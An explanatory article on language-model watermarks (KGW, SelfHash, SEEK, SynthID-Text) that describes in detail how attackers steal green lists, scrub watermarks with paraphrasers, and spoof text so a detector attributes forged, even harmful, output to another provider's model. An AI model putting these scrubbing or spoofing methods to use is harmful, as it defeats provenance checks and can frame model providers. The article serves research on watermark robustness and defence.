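# Do attacks on green-red list watermarks carry over to other language model watermarks?

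## How green-red list watermarks work and what attacking them means

A language model watermark is a hidden statistical signal in machine-written text. Someone with the secret key can test a passage for the signal and conclude, with a known risk of error, that a particular model wrote it. Readers without the key should notice nothing. Model providers could use watermarks to trace spam to its source, and schools could use them to spot coursework written by a chatbot.

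Most published attacks on language model watermarks target one family of schemes, which secretly splits the model's vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list of everything else. Other families hide the signal differently, and whether an attack carries over to them depends on which property of the text it exploits.

### Generating marked text

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its vocabulary typically contains 50,000 tokens or more, according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The model then samples the next token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities,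 and repeats the process.

The scheme in that paper, usually called KGW, steps in between the logits and the softmax:

1. Feed the last h tokens and the secret key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. Use that number to pick a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary as the green list. The rest is red.
3. Add a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
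4. Apply softmax and draw the next token as usual.

The number h is the context size. In the original experiments it was 1, so the single preceding token settled which tokens were green.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e to the power δ. With δ = 2, a common setting, that factor is about 7.4, which would raise the green tokens' total probability from 25% to 71%. The effect is much smaller when one token is already very likely. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" and happens to be red, it still comes up 93% of the time, even if every alternative is green. The watermark is therefore concentrated in passages with many plausible continuations, and is weak in text with few, such as code, boilerplate and memorised quotations.

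But the bonus distorts the model's output. Take a vocabulary of two words with probabilities 90% and 10%, and a key that colours one of the two green, each with equal chance. With δ = 2, the rarer word's probability averages 23% over the two possible keys. *TextSeal* (2026) therefore classes KGW as not "distortion-free". A scheme is called unbiased, or distribution-preserving, if its probabilities, averaged over all possible keys, equal the original model's. Several of the rival families have this property, but it does not necessarily protect them from attack.

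### Detecting it

The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens landed on it. Text written without the key should hit the green list at a rate of γ, so for a passage of L tokens the test statistic is

z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ)).

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the passage contains 90, then z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which here takes 75 green tokens. Under the normal curve, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed that threshold. In their tests on passages of roughly 200 tokens, with the same γ and δ = 2, they detected 99.4% of marked texts and flagged no human-written ones. The marked texts they missed were mostly passages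 where the model had little choice of next token.

Two corrections matter in practice. The first is for repetition. If a human author keeps repeating a phrase whose second word happens to be green, the green count rises even though the text isn't watermarked, so a well-designed detector scores each repeated sequence only once. The second is for the normal curve, which is an approximation. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that it understates the false alarm rate when that rate is very low. In the 90-token example, the normal curve gives a chance of about 3 in 100 billion, while the exact binomial calculation gives about 65 in 100 billion, which is about twenty times as high.

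Such low false positive rates matter because marked text can be rare among the documents a platform scans. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, describe a case where one document in a thousand is marked and the detector catches 90% of those with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million documents, it flags 900 correctly and 999 wrongly. An attack result measured at a lenient threshold may therefore have little bearing on a detector strict enough to use in practice.

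Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 30% of the tokens in a rewritten passage are still green, compared with the 25% expected by chance (γ = 0.25), the expected z reaches 4 after about 1,200 tokens. An attacker therefore has to dilute the watermark more in an essay than in a paragraph to hide it.

A larger context size h makes the green lists harder to learn but the watermark easier to damage by editing. With h = 1, each preceding token has one fixed green list, so an observer with enough text can learn which tokens the watermark favours after it. A larger h multiplies the number of lists and makes each one rarer in any sample, but changing one token then scrambles the lists for the next h positions. With h = 5 and half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues expect a single substitution to turn about 2.5 later tokens red, and they recommend a window of 2 or 3 for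 the simple rule. A variant called Unigram sets h = 0 and uses one green list for everything, so edits barely disturb the watermark, but there is only one list to learn. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tried to avoid the trade-off with SelfHash, which includes the candidate token in the hash and seeds the list from the token with the smallest hash value in the window.

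### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker can see

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) distinguish three goals in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. Stealing means estimating the secret rule from the model's outputs. It does no damage by itself, but an attacker can use the estimate for the other two. Scrubbing means changing a marked text so that the detector no longer flags it, while keeping its meaning and quality, as a student or a spammer might want to do. Spoofing means producing text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model, for instance to pin a hateful message on the company that runs it.

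A calculation in the first KGW paper shows why stealing helps scrubbing. The example text has 1,000 tokens, all green, and half the vocabulary is on the green list. An editor who replaces 200 tokens without knowing the lists turns about 200 tokens red, counting both the replacements and their neighbours, and z falls to about 19. An editor who knows the lists can turn 400 tokens red, twice as many, with the same number of changes, and z falls to 6.3. Both texts would still be detected as watermarked.

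The definition of a successful attack should include text quality, because deleting the text also removes the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues count a spoof only if GPT-4 rates the text at least 6.5 out of 10, and they discard a scrubbed text if its similarity to the original falls below 0.7. Such filters can change how attacks rank. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five scrubbing methods on prompts from web text in *MarkSec*, and the method that removed the most watermarks did not have the most successes once they required acceptable quality.

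Attackers also differ in what they can see. At a minimum, they can send prompts to the watermarked model and read the replies. Some interfaces also return token probabilities or logits, so the attacker can observe a shift in the odds directly instead of estimating it from thousands of samples.

Attacks also differ in how much access they have to the detector. If the detector gives yes-or-no answers, an attacker can check attempts and keep the ones that work. A numerical score reveals far more, because the attacker can swap one token and infer the colours from the change in z. Jovanović and colleagues exclude access to scores for this reason, and their main experiments give the attacker no detector access.

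Unmarked text from the same model helps too, because it shows how often a word would have appeared without the bonus. An attacker might find such text in an archive of replies generated before the provider turned on the watermark. If not, the attacker can use text from another model as the baseline. Jovanović and colleagues found that the mismatch made little difference to their attack.

Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the scheme. Jovanović and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule of cryptography, and assume that everything except the key is public. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) makes the same assumption. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' reliability study instead assumes a user who knows that a watermark exists but not its hash rule, γ or h. A scheme that survives this less informed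 attacker has not been shown to survive one who knows everything but the key, and this difference in assumptions explains much of the apparent disagreement about how robust KGW is.

### Where the other families put the key

All these schemes use a key to steer the choice of words, and they differ in the stage at which the key acts.

- On the logits. KGW and Unigram add their bonus here. SIR also adjusts the logits, but computes the adjustment from the meaning of the preceding text.
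- On the probability distribution. The unbiased watermark of Hu and colleagues moves probability between tokens according to the key, so that the changes cancel out over all keys. DiPmark shifts probability towards a keyed set of tokens under the same constraint.
- On the random draw. Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the dice with keyed random numbers (Gumbel sampling). Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text picks the token through a keyed knockout contest between candidates (tournament sampling). Kuditipudi and colleagues read the random numbers off a long secret sequence, according to position in the text. Christ and colleagues treat the text as binary digits and draw each one with keyed numbers, aiming for cryptographic guarantees.
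- On whole sentences. SemStamp generates candidate sentences until one has a meaning that falls in a region the key allows. Its successor k-SemStamp draws the regions around clusters of similar meaning, so that a paraphrase is more likely to stay inside.

Researchers classify some watermarks differently. The 2023 survey places Hu and colleagues' method under logits, whereas Li and colleagues place it under distribution. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, describe Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme as adding keyed noise to the logits. This description is equally correct, because adding suitably distributed noise and taking the top token amounts to a random draw.

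Watermarks also differ in what determines their random values besides the key, which probably matters more for attacks than the stage at which they act. KGW, Hu and colleagues' method and SynthID-Text act at three different stages, but all three derive their random values from the preceding tokens. When the same few words recur, the same hidden preference can recur, so an attacker can look for it by tallying what follows those words. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme acts on the random draw, as SynthID-Text does, but its values depend on position, so the same tally would not converge on a fixed rule.

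### Three meanings of "the attack generalises"

An attack can carry over to another scheme in three ways. In direct transfer, an attack built for one scheme works unchanged on another. In an adapted attack, the attacker keeps the idea of an earlier attack, such as estimating hidden preferences from samples, but rebuilds it around the other scheme's rule. A scheme-independent attack uses no knowledge of how the watermark works; ordinary paraphrasing is the main example.

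If an attack transfers directly to a second scheme, that suggests the two schemes share the weakness it relies on. If it succeeds only after being adapted, that shows the second scheme has some learnable rule, though finding the rule may take new mathematics, more samples or better access. If an attack doesn't depend on the scheme, its success is almost no evidence about green lists in particular.

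Published claims often don't make these distinctions clear. Jovanović and colleagues write that their attack "transfers well beyond" SelfHash, and their results support this. But the other schemes in that comparison are Unigram and two more KGW variants, which all use green and red lists. The results therefore show direct transfer within one family, with parts of the attack switched off where they do not apply.

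Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, tested Jovanović and colleagues' attack across watermark families, running it on KGW, SynthID-Text and Hu and colleagues' unbiased watermark with 10,000 marked replies for each. To scrub a text, they combined the stolen information with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, and they also reported results for DIPPER alone. The table gives their results for one model, OPT-2.7B, on a set of writing prompts. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

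| Scheme | AUC, paraphraser alone | AUC, with stolen information | Caught at 1% false positives, paraphraser alone | Caught at 1% false positives, with stolen information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.75 | 0.69 | 5% | 8% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.70 | 0.57 | 8% | 4% |
| Unbiased | 0.69 | 0.58 | 6% | 2% |

By AUC, the green-list attack weakens detection more than the paraphraser alone does on all three schemes, which is evidence of direct transfer. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the stolen rule could add little to the paraphraser's effect. The detectors caught 99% or more of marked texts before any attack and 8% or less after paraphrasing alone, so nearly all the scrubbing at that threshold is scheme-independent.

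Zhang and colleagues also built a stronger version, which uses many guesses about which preceding tokens the watermark depends on and chooses among them as it generates text. It pushed the AUC below 0.5 on all three schemes in the same test. Although the design is new, it is not an adapted attack in the sense above, because it does not model a tournament or a reweighted distribution. It still compares how often a token follows a given context in marked and unmarked text, and this works to some degree even on schemes that have no green list.

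## Attacks that recover the green list

A green list changes word frequencies. If a model writes "bank" after "river" far more often with the watermark on than with it off, "bank" is probably green after "river". An attacker who collects enough of these comparisons can approximate the secret rule without learning the key.

### The counting attack

Jovanović and colleagues automated this comparison. Their attacker sends the watermarked model thousands of ordinary prompts and tallies which tokens follow each context in the replies, then does the same tally on unmarked text as a baseline. For each context, the attacker divides each token's frequency in the replies by its frequency in the unmarked text. A ratio above 1 counts as evidence that the token is green, and a ratio below 1 scores zero. The attacker caps the score so that a few extreme ratios don't dominate.

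Suppose a token has a 10% chance of coming next, and the green tokens together have a 25% chance. With δ = 2, the watermark multiplies the weight of every green token by about 7.4. The total weight becomes 0.75 + 0.25 × 7.4 = 2.6, and dividing by this total makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the token is green, its new probability is 0.10 × 7.4 / 2.6, or about 28%, which is 2.8 times the original. If it is red, its new probability is 0.10 / 2.6, or about 4%, which is 0.4 times the original.

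These two cases are easy to tell apart in a large sample. In 100 occurrences of the context, the token would appear about 28 times if green and 4 times if red. They are harder to tell apart in only five occurrences, where a green token would not appear at all 19% of the time and a red one would appear at least once 18% of the time.

A larger context size h therefore leaves the attack with less data for each context. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 replies of up to 800 tokens, or at most 24 million tokens. With h = 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, each context would occur 480 times on average, although common words would account for most of the occurrences. With h = 3, there are 125 trillion possible contexts. Real text uses only a tiny fraction of them, but most of those appear too rarely to give a reliable ratio. The attack reduces the data it needs by ignoring the order of the tokens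 within a context, which it can do because the KGW variants ignore it too. It also discards ratios based on very few observations.

SelfHash has a weakness that eases the shortage. A candidate's colour depends only on the candidate and whichever token has the smallest hash value among the last three tokens and the candidate. A token with an unusually small hash value will therefore usually help determine the colour, whatever its neighbours are. The attacker can then pool every case in which that token appeared in any of the last three positions. Jovanović and colleagues call this a partial context. They guess which token has the smallest hash value by checking which token's individual tally most resembles the tallies for pairs of tokens.

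Sometimes the candidate itself has the smallest value. Its colour then depends on nothing else, so a green candidate becomes more common throughout the model's output. The attack also looks for this increase. Without these two additions, the share of successful forgeries against SelfHash fell from around 80% to below 50%.

### What it achieved in the original tests

An attacker who has the scores applies them to their own model. To spoof, they raise the logit of each candidate token in proportion to its score, much as the watermark does. To scrub, they run a paraphraser and lower the logits of high-scoring tokens. Neither step requires another query to the watermarked model.

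The 30,000 replies would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions*, note that an earlier attack on the simplest KGW rule used a million queries and recovered only the lists that follow common English words.

Jovanović and colleagues gathered the replies with prompts from news articles and then tested the attack on unrelated tasks. They set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary and δ was 4, so the watermark was much stronger than the one in the example above.

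The table gives their results for a watermarked Llama model with 7 billion parameters, on creative writing prompts. KGW-Soft is the original rule with h = 1. Sum is a KGW variant that adds up the hash values of the last three tokens, so all three affect the list. The texts for scrubbing averaged more than 1,000 tokens, because the DIPPER paraphraser alone can scrub most texts under 400 tokens.

| Scheme | Tokens that determine the list | Forged texts accepted | Scrubbed, paraphraser alone | Scrubbed, with stolen information |
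|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | None | 79% | 11% | 94% |
| KGW-Soft | The preceding token | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| SelfHash | The one with the smallest hash, plus the candidate | 81% | 2% | 90% |
| Sum | The last three together | 54% | 79% | 98% |

The SelfHash result was the most surprising, because researchers had regarded that scheme as safe from spoofing and, in long texts, from scrubbing. With a much stricter detector, set to a false positive rate of one in a million, 64% to 79% of the forgeries still passed, depending on the task and the target model. An attacker who could get yes-or-no answers from the detector and kept the best of five attempts succeeded at least 98% of the time.

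The forged text can be unlike anything the target model would write. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model refused every one of a set of harmful requests. Mistral 7B answered nearly all of them, and 87% of its answers passed as the Llama model's work when it used the stolen scores.

Scrubbing with stolen information lowers text quality somewhat. For the Sum variant, similarity to the original fell from 0.92 with the paraphraser alone to 0.88. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text and is usually lower for fluent prose, rose from 4.9 to 7.6.

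### Does resisting one attack weaken resistance to the other?

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a trade-off in which a larger context size h should strengthen resistance to spoofing but weaken resistance to scrubbing. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that the two aims are not at odds, because their attacker both spoofed and scrubbed every scheme in the table.

Both positions fit the numbers, but they apply to different attackers. If the attacker has only a paraphraser, the trade-off holds, since Sum was the hardest scheme to spoof and by far the easiest to scrub. If the attacker has stolen the rule, a small h no longer protects against scrubbing, because the tally that shows which words to use in a forgery also shows which words to avoid. A designer who picks a small h to withstand paraphrasing may therefore be exposed to both spoofing and scrubbing. A large h wouldn't necessarily withstand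 both either, since the paraphraser alone accounted for most of the scrubbing of Sum.

*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* has more direct evidence, because it varies only the window size within SelfHash. Its window sizes count the candidate token. The table shows the share of forgeries that passed at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the share of watermarked texts still detected after ChatGPT paraphrased them, at a 1% false positive rate. SEEK is the paper's new defence.

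| Scheme | Window | Forged texts accepted | Still detected after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfHash | 3 | 98% | 83% |
| SelfHash | 4 | 85% | 74% |
| SelfHash | 6 | 13% | 53% |
| SEEK | 6 | 10% | 81% |

For SelfHash, each increase in window size makes the watermark harder to spoof and easier to scrub, as the trade-off predicts. SEEK gets most of its protection against spoofing from its window of 6, which also protects ordinary SelfHash. Unlike SelfHash, SEEK can use a window of that size without becoming easy to remove by paraphrasing.

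SEEK does this through deliberate hash collisions. In SelfHash, replacing the one token that controls the list usually changes the list. SEEK uses a hash function with only six possible values, so several tokens in the window often share a value, and an editor has to replace all of them to remove it. A hash with six values would normally allow only six green lists, which makes the text repetitive. SEEK therefore divides the vocabulary into six parts and gives each part two possible green lists, chosen by whether any token in the window has that part's hash value. Together the parts allow 2⁶, or 64, combinations.

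SEEK's design may be easier to learn than its window suggests. Each word's colour depends on a single yes-or-no fact about the preceding text, which would be true about two thirds of the time if the hash values were evenly spread. The counting attack would miss this pattern because it tallies exact words, but an attacker who knew the hash function could in principle pool huge numbers of different contexts that share the same answer. The study tested SEEK's resistance to spoofing with the existing counting attack and with a model trained on marked output, neither of which was designed around SEEK's rule. Its scrubbing tests used paraphrasers without stolen information, and its comparisons cover only other green-red schemes. The results therefore show that SEEK resists the counting attack when it is applied unchanged, but they don't show how SEEK would fare against an adapted version.

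### Three attacks with stronger assumptions

The counting attack learns only from contexts that happen to occur in the replies. Wu and Chandrasekaran instead choose the context and prompt the watermarked model to produce a long random series of two phrases that differ only in the last word. Without a watermark, the two phrases should appear about equally often. If one last word is green and the other red, the phrase with the green word should appear more often. A standard statistical test can show whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. The attacker then replaces green words in the marked text with red alternatives.

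This method assumes that the model follows instructions well and that the attacker knows h. A larger h does not hide the lists from this attack, because the attacker can request a rare context as easily as a common one. Wu and Chandrasekaran found that schemes with a smaller h generally resisted their attack better.

They also explain why colour matters in long texts. If a share q of the tokens is green and T is the number of scored tokens, the expected test statistic is

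z = (q − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ)).

An edit that ignores colour leaves some of the original text in place, so q stays above γ and z grows with length. Replacing green words with red ones can push q below γ, and z then falls further below the threshold as the text gets longer.

On Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with h = 4, the attack evaded detection by editing between 25% and 35% of the words, pushing the AUC below 0.5 within that range. Rival methods that ignored colour left the AUC at 0.86 or above even when they could change half the words. The evidence is limited because each evaluation used 50 texts and the colour test was not very accurate. The colour test chose correctly among three answers (one word green, the other green, or both the same) at least half the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The attack also worked less well on a model that often failed to follow the instructions.

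A 2024 attack by Zhaoxi Zhang and co-authors uses mixed-integer programming, a technique for finding the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers. It suits this problem because every token is either green or red. According to Li and colleagues, the optimiser compares marked text with reference text to identify which tokens are probably on the green list. The attacker can then reuse that list on any text. According to *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, the method requires the target model's full vocabulary and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The counting attack needs neither, because it re-tokenizes the replies with the attacker's own model.

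De-Mark, by Ruibo Chen and co-authors, needs the most access. Li and colleagues classify it as requiring live queries and token scores such as probabilities or logits. De-Mark sends the model targeted queries, observes how the watermark affects candidate tokens, and may recover the watermark's parameters as well as its favoured tokens. In Li and colleagues' spoofing runs, De-Mark used about 20,000 token queries, and producing 100 forged texts took more than 11 hours.

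### Why later tests disagree

Li and colleagues ran all of these attacks against KGW on Llama 3.1 8B, with h set to 1 or 3 and γ to 0.25 or 0.5. When they used the counting attack for spoofing, the detector accepted 0% to 1% of the forgeries, far fewer than in the original results.

Other researchers have reproduced the attack with varying success. In Jovanović and colleagues' tests on KGW with h = 1, the detector accepted 80% to 96% of forgeries written by Mistral 7B, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* reports 83% to 91% at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack across watermark families and measured 6% to 89% on KGW, at a more lenient false positive rate of 1%.

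Watermark strength probably explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set δ to 2, while Jovanović and colleagues used 4. In the earlier example, raising δ to 4 would make the token's probability 0.38 if it is green and 0.007 if it is red. The odds between green and red tokens would shift by a factor of 55 instead of 7, so an attacker would learn much more from the same number of replies. In Li and colleagues' spoofing runs, the watermark was also so weak that their detector recognised only 56% to 80% of the genuine watermarked texts.

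A mismatch between the context sizes used by the attack and the watermark can weaken the attack even more. Li and colleagues ran the counting attack with a context of three tokens in every setting, including those where the watermark depended on one. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 marked replies to forge a watermark that depended only on the preceding token. The detector separated forged text from unmarked text with an AUC of 0.997 when their tally tracked that token alone, but the AUC fell to 0.58, close to guessing, when it tracked the three preceding tokens. A mismatch can't explain why Li and colleagues' attack also failed at h = 3, where the context sizes agreed.

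The success of a forgery also depends on the attacker's own model. With OPT-2.7B as the target and creative writing prompts, Zhang and colleagues had 80% of forgeries accepted when they generated them with OPT-1.3B, but 6% with Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute the difference to the vocabulary that the two OPT models share. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 has a different vocabulary from OPT, yet the acceptance rate against it was 55% with OPT-1.3B and only 15% with Qwen. Perhaps a model that spreads probability more evenly over possible next words is easier to push towards the stolen preferences.

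The original forgeries were also longer, averaging about 450 tokens compared with 200 for Zhang and colleagues' forgeries. For the same share of green tokens, the shorter length reduces the expected z by a third. Zhang and colleagues also shifted their model's logits only about half as much. No one has changed these factors one at a time from the original set-up, so the cause of Li and colleagues' near-zero result remains uncertain. The result shows that the counting attack doesn't work reliably without tuning, but it is weak evidence that KGW is safe.

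Zhang and colleagues designed Adaptive Stealing, their stronger version of the counting attack, for an attacker who doesn't know which preceding tokens matter. For a three-token context, it keeps eight tallies, one for each combination of positions, including one that ignores the context. At every step, it picks the tally that most strongly favours words that are plausible at that point and common after the same context in the marked replies. Against KGW on OPT-2.7B, with Qwen writing the forgeries, this raised the share accepted from 6% to 36%. With only 2,000 replies, it matched the counting attack's result from 10,000.

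Adaptive Stealing is less useful to an attacker who already knows the rule. When the watermark depended on one of the last three tokens, at a known position, the best single tally reached an AUC of at least 0.99, while Adaptive Stealing scored between 0.86 and 0.91. It scored only 0.61 when the controlling token was four positions back, beyond the attack's reach. The number of tokens that jointly determine the list therefore matters more than how far back they are, provided that the attack covers those positions.

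Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests of Adaptive Stealing on KGW and two schemes without green lists. They left out SelfHash, for which Jovanović and colleagues had designed the counting attack, because generating 200 tokens with it took over 300 seconds, compared with under 10 for the simpler KGW rule. The counting attack's use of partial contexts helps against SelfHash but made the attack slightly worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so they switched that component off in their main comparison.

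The table shows how often each scrubbing attack removed the watermark in Li and colleagues' tests and, in brackets, how often the resulting text also passed an automatic quality check. Each range covers the two values of γ.

| Attack | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting attack | 75–84% (41–42%) | 83–88% (48–53%) |
| Colour testing | 22–26% (20–23%) | 39–49% (37–46%) |
| Integer programming | 17–33% (10–23%) | 72–78% (44–55%) |
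| De-Mark | 38–61% (27–42%) | 0% (0%) |

The counting attack removed most watermarks in settings where it could forge almost none. A forgery is very unlikely to pass by luck, so spoofing is a good test of whether an attacker has learned the rule. Scrubbing is a poor test because any sufficiently thorough rewrite can remove a watermark. DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that uses no information about the watermark, removed it with acceptable quality in 59% to 80% of cases, a higher rate than the counting attack's in every setting.

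The same caution applies to integer programming, which did much better at h = 3 than at h = 1. A single stolen list should fit the watermark worse as h grows, since the true list depends on more of the context. But each edit also changes the lists for more of the later tokens, and DIPPER's results improved with h too. The attack probably gained more from changing those lists than from knowing which tokens were green.

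Li and colleagues let colour testing replace at most 10% of the text, well below the 25% to 35% that Wu and Chandrasekaran found necessary. Colour testing was the slowest attack in the comparison, taking more than 20 minutes per text.

De-Mark's results are the hardest to interpret. It spoofed KGW in every setting, with 98% to 100% of forgeries accepted and 47% to 64% both accepted and of adequate quality. Yet at h = 3 it scrubbed nothing. An attack that had learned the green lists should do both, and one that hadn't should fail at spoofing. The default settings that Li and colleagues list for De-Mark assume a context of one token, which could explain the failed scrubbing at h = 3 but makes the successful spoofing harder to explain. The forged text may have drawn on output from the watermarked model and so kept some of the genuine signal. Until someone checks, the results at h = 1, where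 spoofing and scrubbing both worked to some degree, are better evidence that De-Mark recovers green lists.

B4, an attack by Huang, Pu and Wan, was the most successful scrubber that learned from marked text. It trains an approximation of the watermarked model's probabilities, without trying to recover a green list, and searches for rewrites that weaken the watermark while staying close to the original text. B4 removed the watermark with acceptable quality in 60% to 83% of cases, which was better than DIPPER in two of the four settings and slightly worse in the other two.

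### Which assumptions depend on green lists

These attacks can exploit three properties of green-red schemes. Every token falls into one of two classes, every green token gets the same boost, and each token keeps its class whenever the relevant context recurs.

Integer programming depends most directly on the division into green and red tokens, since its output is a list of green tokens. Colour testing also assumes this division, because it classifies each pair of words as either one green and one red or two of the same colour. Wu and Chandrasekaran say their colour-testing attack is currently limited to KGW and variants such as Unigram. In a scheme that favours words to many different degrees, comparing two words might still reveal which one the watermark favours, but an attacker would need a new rule for choosing which words to replace.

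Because every green token gets the same boost, anyone who can see the probabilities can easily reverse the watermark. In the earlier example, dividing the weight of every green token by 7.4 and rescaling restores the original 10%. The attacker needs only the colours and the size of the boost, δ. If each token received a different boost, the attacker would need a separate correction for every token in every context. The equal boost matters for an attack like De-Mark, which tries to recover parameters as well as colours.

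The counting attack needs neither property. It gives each token a graded score and would detect a preference whether the watermark doubled a token's probability or raised it by half. It does, however, need the watermark to favor the same tokens whenever a context recurs. If the preferences changed each time, the excesses and shortfalls would average out as the replies accumulated.

Changing keys occasionally does little to break that persistence. Jovanović and colleagues had the watermarked model pick one of several keys at random for each reply and still allowed the attacker only 30,000 queries. About 80% of the SelfHash forgeries still passed with three keys, and 68% to 73% passed with four. The researchers suggest that the signals from different keys rarely interfere with one another because they often appear in different kinds of text.

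They also suggest, but did not test, that unbiased watermarks might resist stealing better, because the stealing attack detects changes in the distribution of text. However, they note that these watermarks preserve the model's probabilities only when averaged over all possible keys, and a provider may use just one. If the watermark is keyed to the preceding words, it then keeps favoring the same words after the same context, and an attacker can try to count them.

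## SynthID-Text under the same attack

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is usually an unbiased watermark of this kind, keyed to the preceding tokens. It was the first language model watermark that a company publicly announced using at large scale.

### Choosing a token by tournament

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout contest between candidate tokens:

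1. Hash the last four tokens and the secret key to produce a random seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a row of secret bits, one for each round, or layer, of the tournament. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. Draw candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. A tournament with m layers needs 2ᵐ candidates, and the same token can appear many times.
4. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first bit goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
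5. Pair the winners again, compare their second bits, and continue until one token remains. That token becomes the next one in the text.

The usual setting is 30 layers, so a literal tournament would need more than a billion candidates for each token of text. Software can skip the contest and calculate each token's chance of winning. Let p be a token's probability before a layer, g its secret bit in that layer, and r the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the probability after the layer as

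p′ = p(1 + g − r).

To derive the formula, note that a pair contains 2p copies of the token on average. Each copy faces an opponent with bit 0 with probability 1 − r and an opponent with bit 1 with probability r. If the token's bit is 1, each copy beats opponents with bit 0 and wins half its matches against opponents with bit 1, so the token's new probability is 2p(1 − r + r/2), or p(2 − r). If the token's bit is 0, each copy loses to opponents with bit 1 and wins a coin toss half the time against opponents with bit 0, so the new probability is p(1 − r).

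Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and the key gives the first a 1 and the second a 0. Then r is 0.5, so the first token's probability rises to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and the second's falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A different key might swap the bits, which would swap the probabilities. If both tokens get the same bit, their probabilities don't change. The four possible bit assignments are equally likely, so each token's probability averages exactly 0.5 over all keys. Under any one key, though, the same context always shifts the probabilities in the same way.

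The next layer starts from the new probabilities. If the first token gets another 1, its probability rises from 0.75 to about 0.94. If the second token gets the 1 instead, the first token's probability falls to about 0.56. Thirty layers multiply the original probability by 30 such factors.

KGW boosts all green tokens equally, but SynthID-Text boosts tokens by different amounts, which matters for stealing. In a tournament, the advantage of a 1 over a 0 depends on r. It triples the odds when r is 0.5 and multiplies them by 11 when r is 0.9. A token's total boost depends on its whole row of bits, so tokens are preferred to many different degrees instead of falling into two classes.

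The two schemes are otherwise more alike than the word "tournament" suggests. Google's developer page *SynthID* describes the open-source version as a step that adjusts the model's logits, which KGW also adjusts. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) derives SynthID-Text's formula without a tournament. In that derivation, each layer optimally balances raising the expected bit against a penalty for moving away from the previous probabilities.

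Google can also run matches with more than two competitors, which strengthens the watermark but means the scheme is no longer unbiased. The results below are for the two-competitor version.

### Why later layers carry less signal

A tournament can favour one token over another only if the tokens drawn for it differ. The chance that two independent draws give the same token is the collision probability C, which equals the sum of the squared token probabilities. *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) uses Google's theorems to show that the winning token's bit in a given layer is 1 with probability (3 − C)/4, compared with 1/2 without a watermark.

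For two equally likely tokens, C is 0.5, so the first bit of the chosen token is 1 with probability 0.625. The first layer makes the odds less even and raises C to 0.5625 on average, so the second bit is 1 with probability 0.609. When one token has a 99% chance from the start, C is about 0.98 and the first bit is 1 with probability only 0.505, so predictable text carries almost no watermark, as with KGW.

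*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates Google's general result that C rises on average with every layer unless only one token is possible. For the two equally likely tokens, the formula implies that C averages at least 0.89 after 30 layers, so if the model returned to the same context under the same key, it would choose the same token at least 89% of the time, on average over keys. An attacker could learn a lot from seeing the model choose a token once in a context, but only about that exact context.

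### Caching

The strong preference would make a reply repeat itself too much when a phrase recurs within it, even though each draw is unbiased by itself. Two draws from a pair of equally likely tokens agree half the time without a watermark, but they would agree at least 89% of the time with 30 layers and the same context.

Google's remedy is caching, which Dathathri and colleagues call repeated context masking. The model records the contexts it has already used, and when one recurs, it draws the next token from its ordinary probabilities, without the watermark. In the configuration that Google tested, this makes the whole reply unbiased, as well as each token.

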